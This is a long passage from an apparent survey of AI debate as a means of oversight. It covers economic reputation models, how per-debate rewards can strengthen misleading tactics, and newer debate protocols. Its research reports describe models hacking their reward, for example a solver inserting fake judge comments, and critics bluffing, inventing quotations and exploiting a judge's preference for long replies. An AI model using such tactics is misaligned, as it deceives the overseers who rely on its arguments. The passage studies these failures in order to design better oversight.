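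Suppose an expert's forecasts come true 90 percent of the time if she prepares carefully and 60 percent of the time if she doesn't. A listener believes that she either always prepares or never does. If he is 50 percent sure that she always prepares, one failed forecast lowers his confidence to 20 percent, but if he is 99 percent sure, it falls only to 96 percent. An expert with an excellent reputation therefore loses very little if she skips the preparation once.

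She will face the same temptation again. If she skips the preparation one time in ten, her forecasts come true 87 percent of the time instead of 90. Listeners couldn't notice the difference in a dozen forecasts, but over thousands they can work out that she is not the committed type. Cripps and colleagues proved that a normal player's reputation must eventually disappear in this way, unless it is for conduct that would be an equilibrium in a single meeting where everyone knew the player's type, and so needs no reputation to sustain it.

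The proof requires that listeners can't directly see whether the expert has prepared. If they could, her first lapse would reveal her type, and the threat of losing their trust could keep her careful permanently. The proof also concerns the very long run, and a patient expert can still profit from her reputation for a long time.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing uncertainty about what the player is like. Wolitzky describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept and may switch between the two, for instance when it gets new owners. If good work is cheap enough, a competent firm can then have a reason to work hard indefinitely, because customers never become so sure of its competence that they ignore a failure. If the firm's type is redrawn every period, this incentive disappears, since customers can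 learn nothing about the present firm from past results. A lasting reputation therefore requires some turnover in this model, although high staff turnover made the Justice Department's reputation harder to maintain.

### When honesty pays

Fudenberg and colleagues identified conditions under which a patient player can count on a high payoff from a reputation for honesty. In their model, the player makes a promise to a new partner each period, and later partners learn whether the player kept it. An honest type chooses its promises in its own interest but always keeps them, while an opportunistic type may break them.

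Their main example is a firm whose costs vary each period, unseen by customers. When costs are low, the firm earns 1 by delivering high quality to a customer who trusts it. When costs are high, it would lose 1 by doing so, and it does better to announce low quality, sell nothing and earn 0. If costs are low 80 percent of the time, a firm whose announcements customers believe earns 0.8 per period on average. A firm that protected a reputation for always delivering high quality would earn only 0.6, because it would have to deliver at a loss when costs are high. A reputation for honesty is worth more because it lets the firm adjust what it offers to its costs.

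But customers may never start to believe the firm. If the firm can always choose either quality, there is an equilibrium in which customers treat any promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty. An honest firm then announces low quality, sells nothing and earns 0, so it never gets to show that it would keep a promise of high quality. As in Morris's model, people hold a statement against the speaker before they know whether it is true.

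This equilibrium breaks down if each action is sometimes the only one available. A contractor who is ill can't do good work, and a firm that expects an inspection may not be able to risk bad work. An honest firm will then sometimes promise high quality because it has no other option, so customers can't take the promise as proof of dishonesty. Each time the firm keeps a promise they doubted, they become more confident that it is honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before they believe the firm, and a patient firm loses little by waiting. In the example, if each quality is the only one available 1 percent of the time, a patient firm earns at least about 0.78 per period in every equilibrium.

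The guarantee also requires that customers think from the start that the firm might be honest, and that they have evidence, even if imperfect, about whether it kept its earlier promises. The proof covers only customers who know little about the content of those promises. Fudenberg and colleagues left open the case in which some actions are occasionally unavailable and customers can see everything the firm has promised and done.

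In an extension of the model that is closer to ordinary advice, the firm makes a product, sees how good it is and describes it to the customer. Honesty again guarantees a high payoff as long as any level of effort could produce any quality. But if quality depends only on effort, the self-fulfilling suspicion returns. A customer who hears that the product is good can assume the firm is lying, and an honest firm that expects this has no reason to make a good product.

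In the main model, an opportunistic firm's guaranteed payoff is also at least as high as an honest firm's, because it can make the same promises and keep them. The guarantee therefore does not rule out broken promises, even to customers who trust the firm.

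## A debater trained by self-play: what carries over from one debate to the next

The advisers and firms in these models weigh what a statement gains them today against how it may hurt them with later listeners. Training a debater involves no such comparison unless the developer builds it in. Training uses the results of debates to adjust the debater's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each word. Whether a debater learns to protect a reputation therefore depends on which results make which words more or less likely.

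### One training step

Two copies of the model debate a question. They write their speeches one word at a time, picking each word at random according to probabilities that the weights determine. After the judge picks a winner, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the winner's words more probable in similar debates and the loser's less probable. The next debate uses the updated model.

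The simplest version of this procedure is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. After debate k, it changes the weights θ for each debater by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R_k - b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid h_t).$$

Here w_t is the debater's t-th word, h_t is the question and everything said before that word, and π_θ(w_t | h_t) is the probability the model gave that word. The expression beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make the word more probable. R_k is 1 if the debater won and 0 if it lost, b is a baseline (here ½), and α is a small number that sets the step size. The winner's words get a factor of +½ and the loser's a factor of −½, so the formula pushes the weights towards making the winner's words more probable and the loser's less probable.

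Every word in a speech gets the same credit, including words that made no difference, so a misleading sentence becomes more probable if the debater won for some other reason. Over thousands of debates these accidents mostly cancel out, leaving the average effect of each tactic on winning.

The only result in the formula is R_k. The result of the next debate, R_{k+1}, does not appear, so it cannot affect how training treats today's words. A developer who wanted the debater to have a stake across debates would have to replace R_k with

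$$R_k + \delta R_{k+1} + \delta^2 R_{k+2} + \dots$$

where δ is the discount factor. A per-debate reward is this sum with δ = 0, the value at which the threat of lost trust deters nothing.

Actual training runs are more complicated, but the reward still comes from a single debate. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn of a debate at random, have the model write several versions of it, and continue each version to a verdict. The judge votes eight times on each version. If six votes favour the model that solved the problem, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training then updates the weights using only the words in the chosen turn. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained their model on comparisons between pairs of speeches. They scored each speech by the judge's confidence in the speaker's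 side at the end of that debate.

### What the weights keep and the judge forgets

The model's weights carry over from one debate to the next. If an evasive phrase wins a debate, the model becomes slightly more likely to use it again. A debater can therefore pick up habits from earlier debates without having any stake in how later ones turn out. A lawyer who gets away with a misleading statement may also grow bolder, but can still suffer if the judge finds out later.

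The judge usually remembers nothing from one debate to the next. Kenton and colleagues froze their judge, and Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs beforehand, never on transcripts from the debaters they were training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each human participant judged only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence the judgment. This is sensible experimental design, but debaters can't build a reputation with a judge who has no memory of their earlier debates.

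Irving and colleagues considered whether letting debaters use information from past debates would change the best way to play. They argued that it would not, because a player in a repeated zero-sum game loses nothing by treating each game separately. This holds if one game does not affect the next. If the judge also remembered past debates, a lie discovered in one debate would make later ones harder to win, and a debater that ignored this could do worse over the whole series.

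### A misleading tactic that pays

Suppose two equally able debaters each win half of their debates if both argue honestly. One of them starts using a misleading tactic, such as inventing a quotation. The tactic wins 80 percent of the time when the judge does not notice it and 10 percent when the judge does. If the judge misses it 70 percent of the time, the debater's overall chance of winning is

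$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59.$$

Training will strengthen the tactic, since 59 percent is better than 50. If the model uses it with probability p, the average push towards using it more is proportional to p(1 − p) × 0.09. This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the tactic spreads until the debater uses it almost always. The push is zero at p = 0, so a tactic the model never tries cannot spread. At p = 0.01 the push is only about a twenty-fifth of what it is at p = 0.5, so a rarely used tactic spreads slowly at first.

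In self-play the opponent learns the tactic too. If the two debaters' advantages then cancel, each wins half the time, as before training, but the judge is worse off. A debater that went back to honesty would win only 41 percent of debates, so training keeps both of them misleading the judge. A steady win rate in self-play is therefore a poor guide to what the debaters are learning. Kenton and colleagues instead tested versions of each player against earlier and later versions of its opponent.

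Now suppose that a judge who notices the tactic distrusts the debater for the next five debates, and that its chance of winning each of them falls from 50 to 30 percent. The expected cost of using the tactic once is

$$0.3 \times (0.50 - 0.30) \times 5 = 0.30 \text{ wins},$$

compared with an immediate gain of 0.09. If later debates count as much as the present one, even two debates of distrust would be enough to make the tactic a bad bet. With five, the tactic stops paying once δ is above about 0.62.

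This disadvantage affects what the debater learns only if the judge remembers earlier debates and training credits the results of later debates to what the debater says now. The table shows the average number of wins that training would credit to one use of the tactic, compared with arguing honestly, when later debates count in full.

| | Judge forgets | Judge distrusts for five debates |
|---|---|---|
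| **Reward covers one debate** | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| **Reward includes later debates** | +0.09 | −0.21 |

If the judge remembers but the reward covers only one debate, the debater loses more often after being caught, but training attributes those losses to what it said in the later debates, which may have been honest. If the reward includes later debates but the judge forgets, the later results are the same on average whatever the debater says in the current one. Including them adds noise to the training signal without making the tactic less attractive.

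In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so a judge who distrusted the whole model would distrust both sides equally, and neither would be more likely to lose. For reputation to matter, the developer would have to give the copies lasting identities, show the judge each copy's record, and reward or penalize a copy's statements for its own later results but not for other copies'. Courts already have most of this because lawyers appear under their own names.

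These changes would not guarantee honesty. A debater with a stake in future debates might, like the enemy in Sobel's model, tell the truth until a lie is worth more. It might also gain by going easy on an opponent it will meet again, which could lead to collusion.

The tactic can also fail without any memory of earlier debates. If the judge noticed it more than about 43 percent of the time, a debater using it would win less than half of its debates, and ordinary per-debate training would weaken the tactic. The opponent can help the judge by pointing out the invented quotation, and newer debate rules try to make this kind of exposure more reliable. This approach avoids the problems of identity and memory, but it doesn't protect against lies that nobody exposes before the verdict.

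### Giving a tactic a bad reputation

A developer can give the judge a kind of memory by retraining it on past debates whose correct answers are known. If debaters who invented quotations were usually defending wrong answers, the judge can learn to distrust unsupported quotations. In the example, if the judge noticed 50 percent of uses instead of 30 percent, the tactic's win rate would fall to 45 percent, and training would then discourage the tactic.

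The judge now distrusts the tactic, but not the debater that used it. A debater that invented a thousand quotations faces the same judge as one that invented none, and either can win by arguing honestly. The retraining also doesn't protect against a new tactic until the developer has collected examples of it. By contrast, if a lawyer is caught inventing a quotation, the judge may also check her dates and figures, so one discovery can deter several kinds of dishonesty.

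Honest debaters can suffer as well. Suppose debaters claimed in 100 past debates that the question contained a mistake, and the claim was false in 80 of them. A judge trained on those debates will doubt the next such claim, even if it is true. Debaters may then learn not to point out real mistakes. Similarly, Morris's good adviser loses credibility when she makes a correct statement that bad advisers also make.

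Retraining the judge also requires correct answers. Irving and colleagues warned that training the judge together with the debaters would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it assumes we already know the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. A developer could retrain the judge on questions people can already answer and hope the lesson carries over to harder ones, but the judge would probably still miss a tactic that works only where nobody can check the answer.

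Training can make a judge less gullible in some respects. Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as their judge. Before training, it agreed with a lone adviser 72 percent of the time, although the adviser was defending the correct answer in only half the cases. Training it on human judgments from earlier experiments made it more accurate and its stated confidence more reliable. Kenton and colleagues, however, think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than repeated updates to the source of reward are, because a more capable model is also a more capable critic.

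### Training that brings later rounds back in

A developer may unintentionally give a learner a stake in later rounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent trained only on the present round should therefore defect, even though always defecting averages −½ points per round and always cooperating averages 0.

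Agents trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0 learned to defect. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many agents learned to cooperate, even though the reward was unchanged. This common tuning method trains several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

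Krueger and colleagues identified two mechanisms that could cause this. One is selection over a longer period. If the developer compares learners after many rounds, those that cooperated earlier have collected the benefits and are more likely to survive. The other is a correlation between an agent's present and past moves. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with a good starting position. The learning algorithm may then credit the present move for that position.

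The correlation effect appeared even without a population of learners. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action from past rewards, still cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs when its discount factor was set to 0. Setting δ to 0 in the formula is therefore not always enough to make a learner ignore the future.

The same could happen with debaters if the judge remembered them. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a debater on per-debate rewards and keeps the version that wins the most debates over a long series. In the earlier example, a version that misleads the judge whenever the judge trusts it would get caught after 3.3 debates on average, and would then win only 30 percent of the next five. Over the whole series it would win about 42 percent, while an honest version would win 50 percent. The developer would keep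 the honest version, even though the reward within each debate favoured misleading the judge. This calculation assumes the versions don't change, but per-debate training would be pushing all of them towards misleading the judge.

Selection over a longer period can also favour worse behaviour. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommendation system that was scored on how well it predicted which articles users would click. With population-based training, its predictions improved faster, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. Some of the improvement could come from making users easier to predict. If a developer retrained a judge on debate transcripts and selected debaters by their long-run success, debaters might gain from making the judge easier to persuade.

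As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tested moving learners constantly between copies of the environment, so that one learner's restraint benefits another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. In debate training, a judge that starts afresh each time already removes the most obvious link between one debate and the next. The group's experiments were small (the prisoner's dilemma agent had a single adjustable number), so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in a language model.

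### Early experiments with debaters

Irving and colleagues' original experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge identified 88.9 percent. With four pixels, the same change raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

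These players chose each pixel by simulating thousands of ways the game could continue, and they did not learn from one game to the next. The honest player had an advantage even without a reputation, because players could reveal only real pixels and the liar had to make them fit the wrong digit. When the liar could change which digit it claimed during the game, the honest player's average win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 percent.

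Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate.

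They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model tries to persuade the judge of an assigned answer. Training consultants made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. Trained debaters used almost twice as many quoted words as before training, whereas consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters' success with the trained judge also carried over more reliably to a different, untrained judge, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.51 for consultants.

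But the debaters may not have learned to refute each other. The judge was right in 77 percent of debates and in 75 percent of cases where it read speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. It was just as accurate in debates with only one round, which left no chance to reply, as in those with two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers. The result is also weak evidence about the debaters' honesty, since training rewarded them for making a wrong answer convincing whenever they had to defend one.

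### Newer experiments and judge exploitation

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer to each mathematics problem. They compared debate with training in which the same judge read the solution without hearing from a critic. At its best, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6 percent of new problems, and the model trained by debate solved 74.7 percent. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The gain from debate is modest, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they count several attempts at one problem as independent.

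The critic's larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, these tricks did not take hold, although the model still took some shortcuts.

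The critic's behaviour illustrates the effect of a per-debate reward. Its instructions were to put truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. But its reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not receive, so confirming a correct solution earned it close to nothing, while a quibble about the wording of the problem sometimes won a few votes. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Critics instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way.

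In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy was low at first, but with training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers were easier to defend. In both tests, the debater moved towards whatever won the current debate, which was honest problem-solving by the solver and nitpicking by the critic.

Preventing the critic from exploiting the judge took effort. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge favoured long replies, so the critic learned to write much longer ones and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic often bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy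 almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

They also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The results suggested that the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge tends to make the same errors on many questions, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. If so, training has many more chances to strengthen a trick that works on many questions than a skill that only a few problems need.

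In other recent work, Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under a newer set of debate rules to study how the incentives go wrong in practice.

The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) used a substitute for training that needs less compute. It had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that did best with the judge. On coding problems without a critic, stronger selection made solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, but also selecting the best critiques brought no clear gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver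 was no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that Arcadia Alignment's method selects within each question separately, so it cannot find a trick that works on many questions. A solver in long training could find such a trick and defeat a fixed critic with it.

### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

If debaters were naturally more persuasive when sincere, a per-debate reward could favour honesty even with a judge who remembered no earlier debates. In the earlier example, sincerity would have to raise an honest debater's win rate by more than 9 percentage points to outweigh the loss of the misleading tactic.

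Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found some evidence for such an advantage. They asked four language models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each question. They kept the 145 on which every model's answers stayed consistent, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other with a weaker model as judge, arguing both sides of each question. All four were more persuasive when arguing the side that matched their earlier answers.

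Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent answer is weak evidence of belief. The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the result. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever debater defended it. Language models often learn from similar text, so a debater's supposed belief may often be the view the judge already favoured. The debater would then win more often on that side without arguing any better.

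Another comparison points in the opposite direction. Carro and colleagues gave a different model pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides. It rated the arguments that contradicted the debater's supposed belief as clearer and more relevant. When debaters could choose a side and were told that the judge was likely to disagree with their earlier answer, they often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer.

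None of these models had been trained to debate, and questions of opinion have no agreed answer to check the verdicts against. Training might remove any advantage of being sincere, particularly if it rewards debaters for defending whichever side they are assigned. Carro and colleagues point out that deception takes people less effort with practice, but they do not know whether the same is true of AI systems.

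## Debate rules that make honesty pay within a single debate

A debater with no reputation to protect still has a reason to be honest if lying raises its chance of losing the current debate. Irving and colleagues hoped lying would usually have this effect because they expected lies to be harder to defend than to refute. Theorists have since looked for debate rules under which they can prove that it does.

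### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Many of these rules let a debater break a large claim into smaller ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a single step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the company uses. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

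If a false claim always depends on at least one false subclaim, an honest opponent can keep choosing false subclaims until one is simple enough for the judge to see the error. This works only if the opponent knows which subclaims are false. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their collaborators described "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters may know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

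Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. A debater, Alice, claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of the ten subclaims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he picks the wrong range, Alice can defend it truthfully. In an argument with ten subclaims at each of six levels and a single flaw at the bottom, a debater who guesses will find the flaw one time in a million.

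An earlier solution required Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. This prevents her from hiding a flaw, but the debaters can no longer save work by examining only the part they disagree about.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by asking Bob how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one. The debate has five steps.

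1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
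5. At the last level, the human judge answers the small question that remains.

Alice first receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more probable Bob rated her answer. She can then earn more by catching Bob in a contradiction. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 30 percent, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 70 percent. If Alice said 30 percent was too low, she earns 0.4 times that round's stakes, and if she said it was too high, she loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the probability implied by Bob's subclaims. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round.

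These rewards make the trick with the prime number useless. Bob says that x has no chance of being prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. His estimates agree with each other, so Alice cannot catch him in a contradiction. He gives each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

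An honest Alice can do better if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. Suppose Alice says that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

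With one level of subclaims, the stakes in this example are 1/16 for the first reward, 1/4 for the next round and 1 for the last. If Bob honestly gives Alice's claim a probability of 100 percent, she earns 1/16. If he says 0 percent and then gives accurate probabilities for the studies, he contradicts himself and loses 1/4. He could avoid the contradiction by doubting the studies too, but he would have to give at least one favourable study a probability 25 percentage points too low. Alice would pick that study, and Bob would again lose at least 1/4 when the judge answered, so he loses more by lying than by being honest.

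This protection fails if a single error could overturn the conclusion. Suppose x is prime and Alice shows it by checking 100 ranges. Bob can falsely claim that exactly one range contains a factor. Whichever range Alice picks, his estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, so at the same stakes she earns 0.01 instead of 1/16. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that honest debaters will lose with arguments like this one, because under their rules such arguments can't be distinguished from obfuscated ones. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but she may not have one.

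They prove a guarantee for each side. In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however capable Bob is, if her argument is stable and she can answer all its subclaims. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her arguments are unstable.

Bob's guarantee has practical limits. His computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, so it is comparable to Alice's only if q is small. With ten subclaims, the factor is about a billion. The proof also builds Bob's strategy using the correct answers, which nobody has during training, so it shows that a good enough strategy exists but not that training will find it.

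Their theorem about the outcome of training also requires almost every question to have a stable argument that Alice can complete. With ρ = 4 and three levels, guaranteeing 95 percent correct answers means that only about one question in 25,600 can lack such an argument. Training might succeed under weaker conditions, but the theorem does not cover them. The 2026 version also corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

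### Choosing a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer to every subclaim, and Bob picks one at random to debate further. The rules limit how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn Alice's conclusion, so that Bob has a reasonable chance of hitting an error.

The measure they use is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Give each subclaim i a weight t_i, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

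$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i \quad\text{with}\quad t_i\ge 0 \ \text{ and }\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

Suppose the debaters agree to accept a claim if most of nine papers support it, and Alice says that six do. If she is wrong about one of the six, the other five are still a majority, so it takes two errors to change the result. A weight of ½ on each of the six papers gives every pair a total of 1, so ρ is 3. Bob picks one of the six at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of the six do not support the claim, so he has at least a one in three chance of picking one that doesn't. If Alice says that only five papers support the claim, one error would change the result, and ρ is 5. If the claim needed the support of all nine papers, ρ would be 9.

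In each round, Alice loses immediately if her answers don't imply her conclusion or if their sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with it. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Alice always wins if she is honest and her argument stays within the limit. If her original answer is false, every round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another false claim, so she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 3 and two levels, she then wins at most eight debates in nine. This penalty is small, but it applies in the same debate, so it can influence a debater whose reward covers only that debate.

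Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that on every question that meets their conditions, it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy, and the proof limits only her average reward over many questions, so she might still gain from lying about a few of them. Under the newer rules, Bob can use the same method whatever strategy Alice uses, without knowing which of her subclaims are false.

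But honesty may not pay when the evidence is close. Suppose exactly five of the nine papers support the claim and the sensitivity limit is 3. If Alice reports this, she loses immediately. If she says a sixth paper supports it, she passes the test, and Bob finds the false statement only one time in six. Unless she has a sturdier argument, a reward for winning a single debate would teach her to exaggerate. Repeating the debate would make exaggerating riskier, since she could do it in 20 debates without being caught only about 3 percent of the time.

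Li and colleagues also rely on repetition to catch false answers. The number of debates needed is proportional to ρ^d log n, where d is the number of levels and n is the length of the question. Each debate takes one human judgment. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a false answer has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, so about 290 debates would expose it with 99 percent probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take nearly a million judgments.

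They also prove that no other method that uses the judge only by asking questions can do much better. For any checker that asks m questions, the errors can be placed so that it finds one with probability at most m/ρ^d. In the example, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 63 judgments, even with help from an honest Bob. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ.

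This lower bound is a problem for arguments in which every step is essential. A mathematical proof with 100 such steps has a sensitivity of 100 at a single level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### When debaters can select evidence but not invent it

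A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false, by presenting only the evidence that helps its side. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies this problem in a setting where the debaters care only about winning but the judge can verify everything they submit.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether productivity more often rose or fell after past increases in the minimum wage. Two economists with opposite views each submit four historical cases. One has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8, so both can easily find four, and the politician cannot see who has more.

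The politician can find out which economist has more cases by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The letters have nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. A more systematic method is to rank all possible submissions at random before the debate and let the economist with the higher-ranked submission win. The economist with 32 cases can make 35,960 sets of four, and the other can make only 70. By Heckett and Conitzer's formula, the wrong side wins at most about 0.2 percent of the time. If each economist also knows which cases the other has, a more complicated rule can reduce the error below 0.004 percent.

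These rules make the better-supported side win even if neither economist is candid about the opposing evidence. They work only if the correct side has more evidence to choose from and the politician can commit to the rule in advance. They would also be hard to use in an ordinary debate. The rule for this small example, written out in full, is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

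### The case for collaborative debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that competition itself gives debaters poor incentives. They treat debate as "cheap talk", in which a debater's payoff depends only on the verdict and not directly on what it says. Such games have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the judge ignores the debaters, so they have no reason to say anything informative, which makes the judge right to ignore them. Competition alone therefore cannot guarantee that debate helps the judge, although Chen and colleagues accept that it sometimes does.

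One proposal is a collaborative debate in which both sides try to supply missing evidence and acknowledge each other's correct points. The theory behind it ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate, but the comparison is uneven because it uses competitive debate's worst equilibrium and collaborative debate's best. The theory also assumes that collaborative debaters want to give the judge information about the correct answer. A developer would still have to find a way to reward this without knowing the answer.

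In their experiments, pairs of language models looked for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. The methods tested included competitive debate, collaborative debate, and a version in which the models tried to reach a consensus. The table gives average scores out of 100 over ten runs. The score combines the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real, and gives more weight to the first. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge where the method needed one.

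| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate did much better than competitive debate for every pair of models, but its advantage over the better model working alone was small, and in one case it did worse. Part of the gap between the two kinds of debate arose because the collaborative models debated only when their first answers differed, while the competitive models debated every answer, even when they agreed. When Chen and colleagues let the competitive models skip debate when they agreed, their scores improved but remained below the collaborative scores for every pair.

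Competitive debaters also made more claims that the evidence contradicted, which fits the argument about incentives. But Chen and colleagues only told the models to compete or collaborate and did not train them with different rewards, so the experiments are better evidence about how models respond to these instructions than about what they would learn from competing. Kenton and colleagues did train a solver against a critic, and it solved slightly more problems than one trained without a critic.

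Chen and colleagues classify prover-estimator debate as competitive, but their objection does not apply to it. In their model, the verdict depends only on what the debaters have said. In prover-estimator debate and under Li and colleagues' rules, the result also depends on the judge's own answer to a small question. If Alice babbled under Li and colleagues' rules, she would risk losing debates that she could have won honestly, so babbling is not an equilibrium when she has a sturdy argument. Heckett and Conitzer's economists cannot babble freely either, because they have to submit real cases.

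The objection does apply when a judge reads the speeches and decides which side is more convincing, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments. It would also apply to the newer rules if the debaters could persuade the judge to answer the last question incorrectly.

### What the proofs assume about judges and debaters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both assume that the judge answers small questions correctly. Even rare mistakes can matter when a developer repeats the debate many times. Suppose the judge gets one question in a hundred wrong, and the developer rejects Alice's answer if she loses any of 290 debates. The developer would then reject an honest Alice's answer about 95 percent of the time. The developer could instead compare the number of debates she loses with the number expected from the judge's mistakes, but that would take many more debates.

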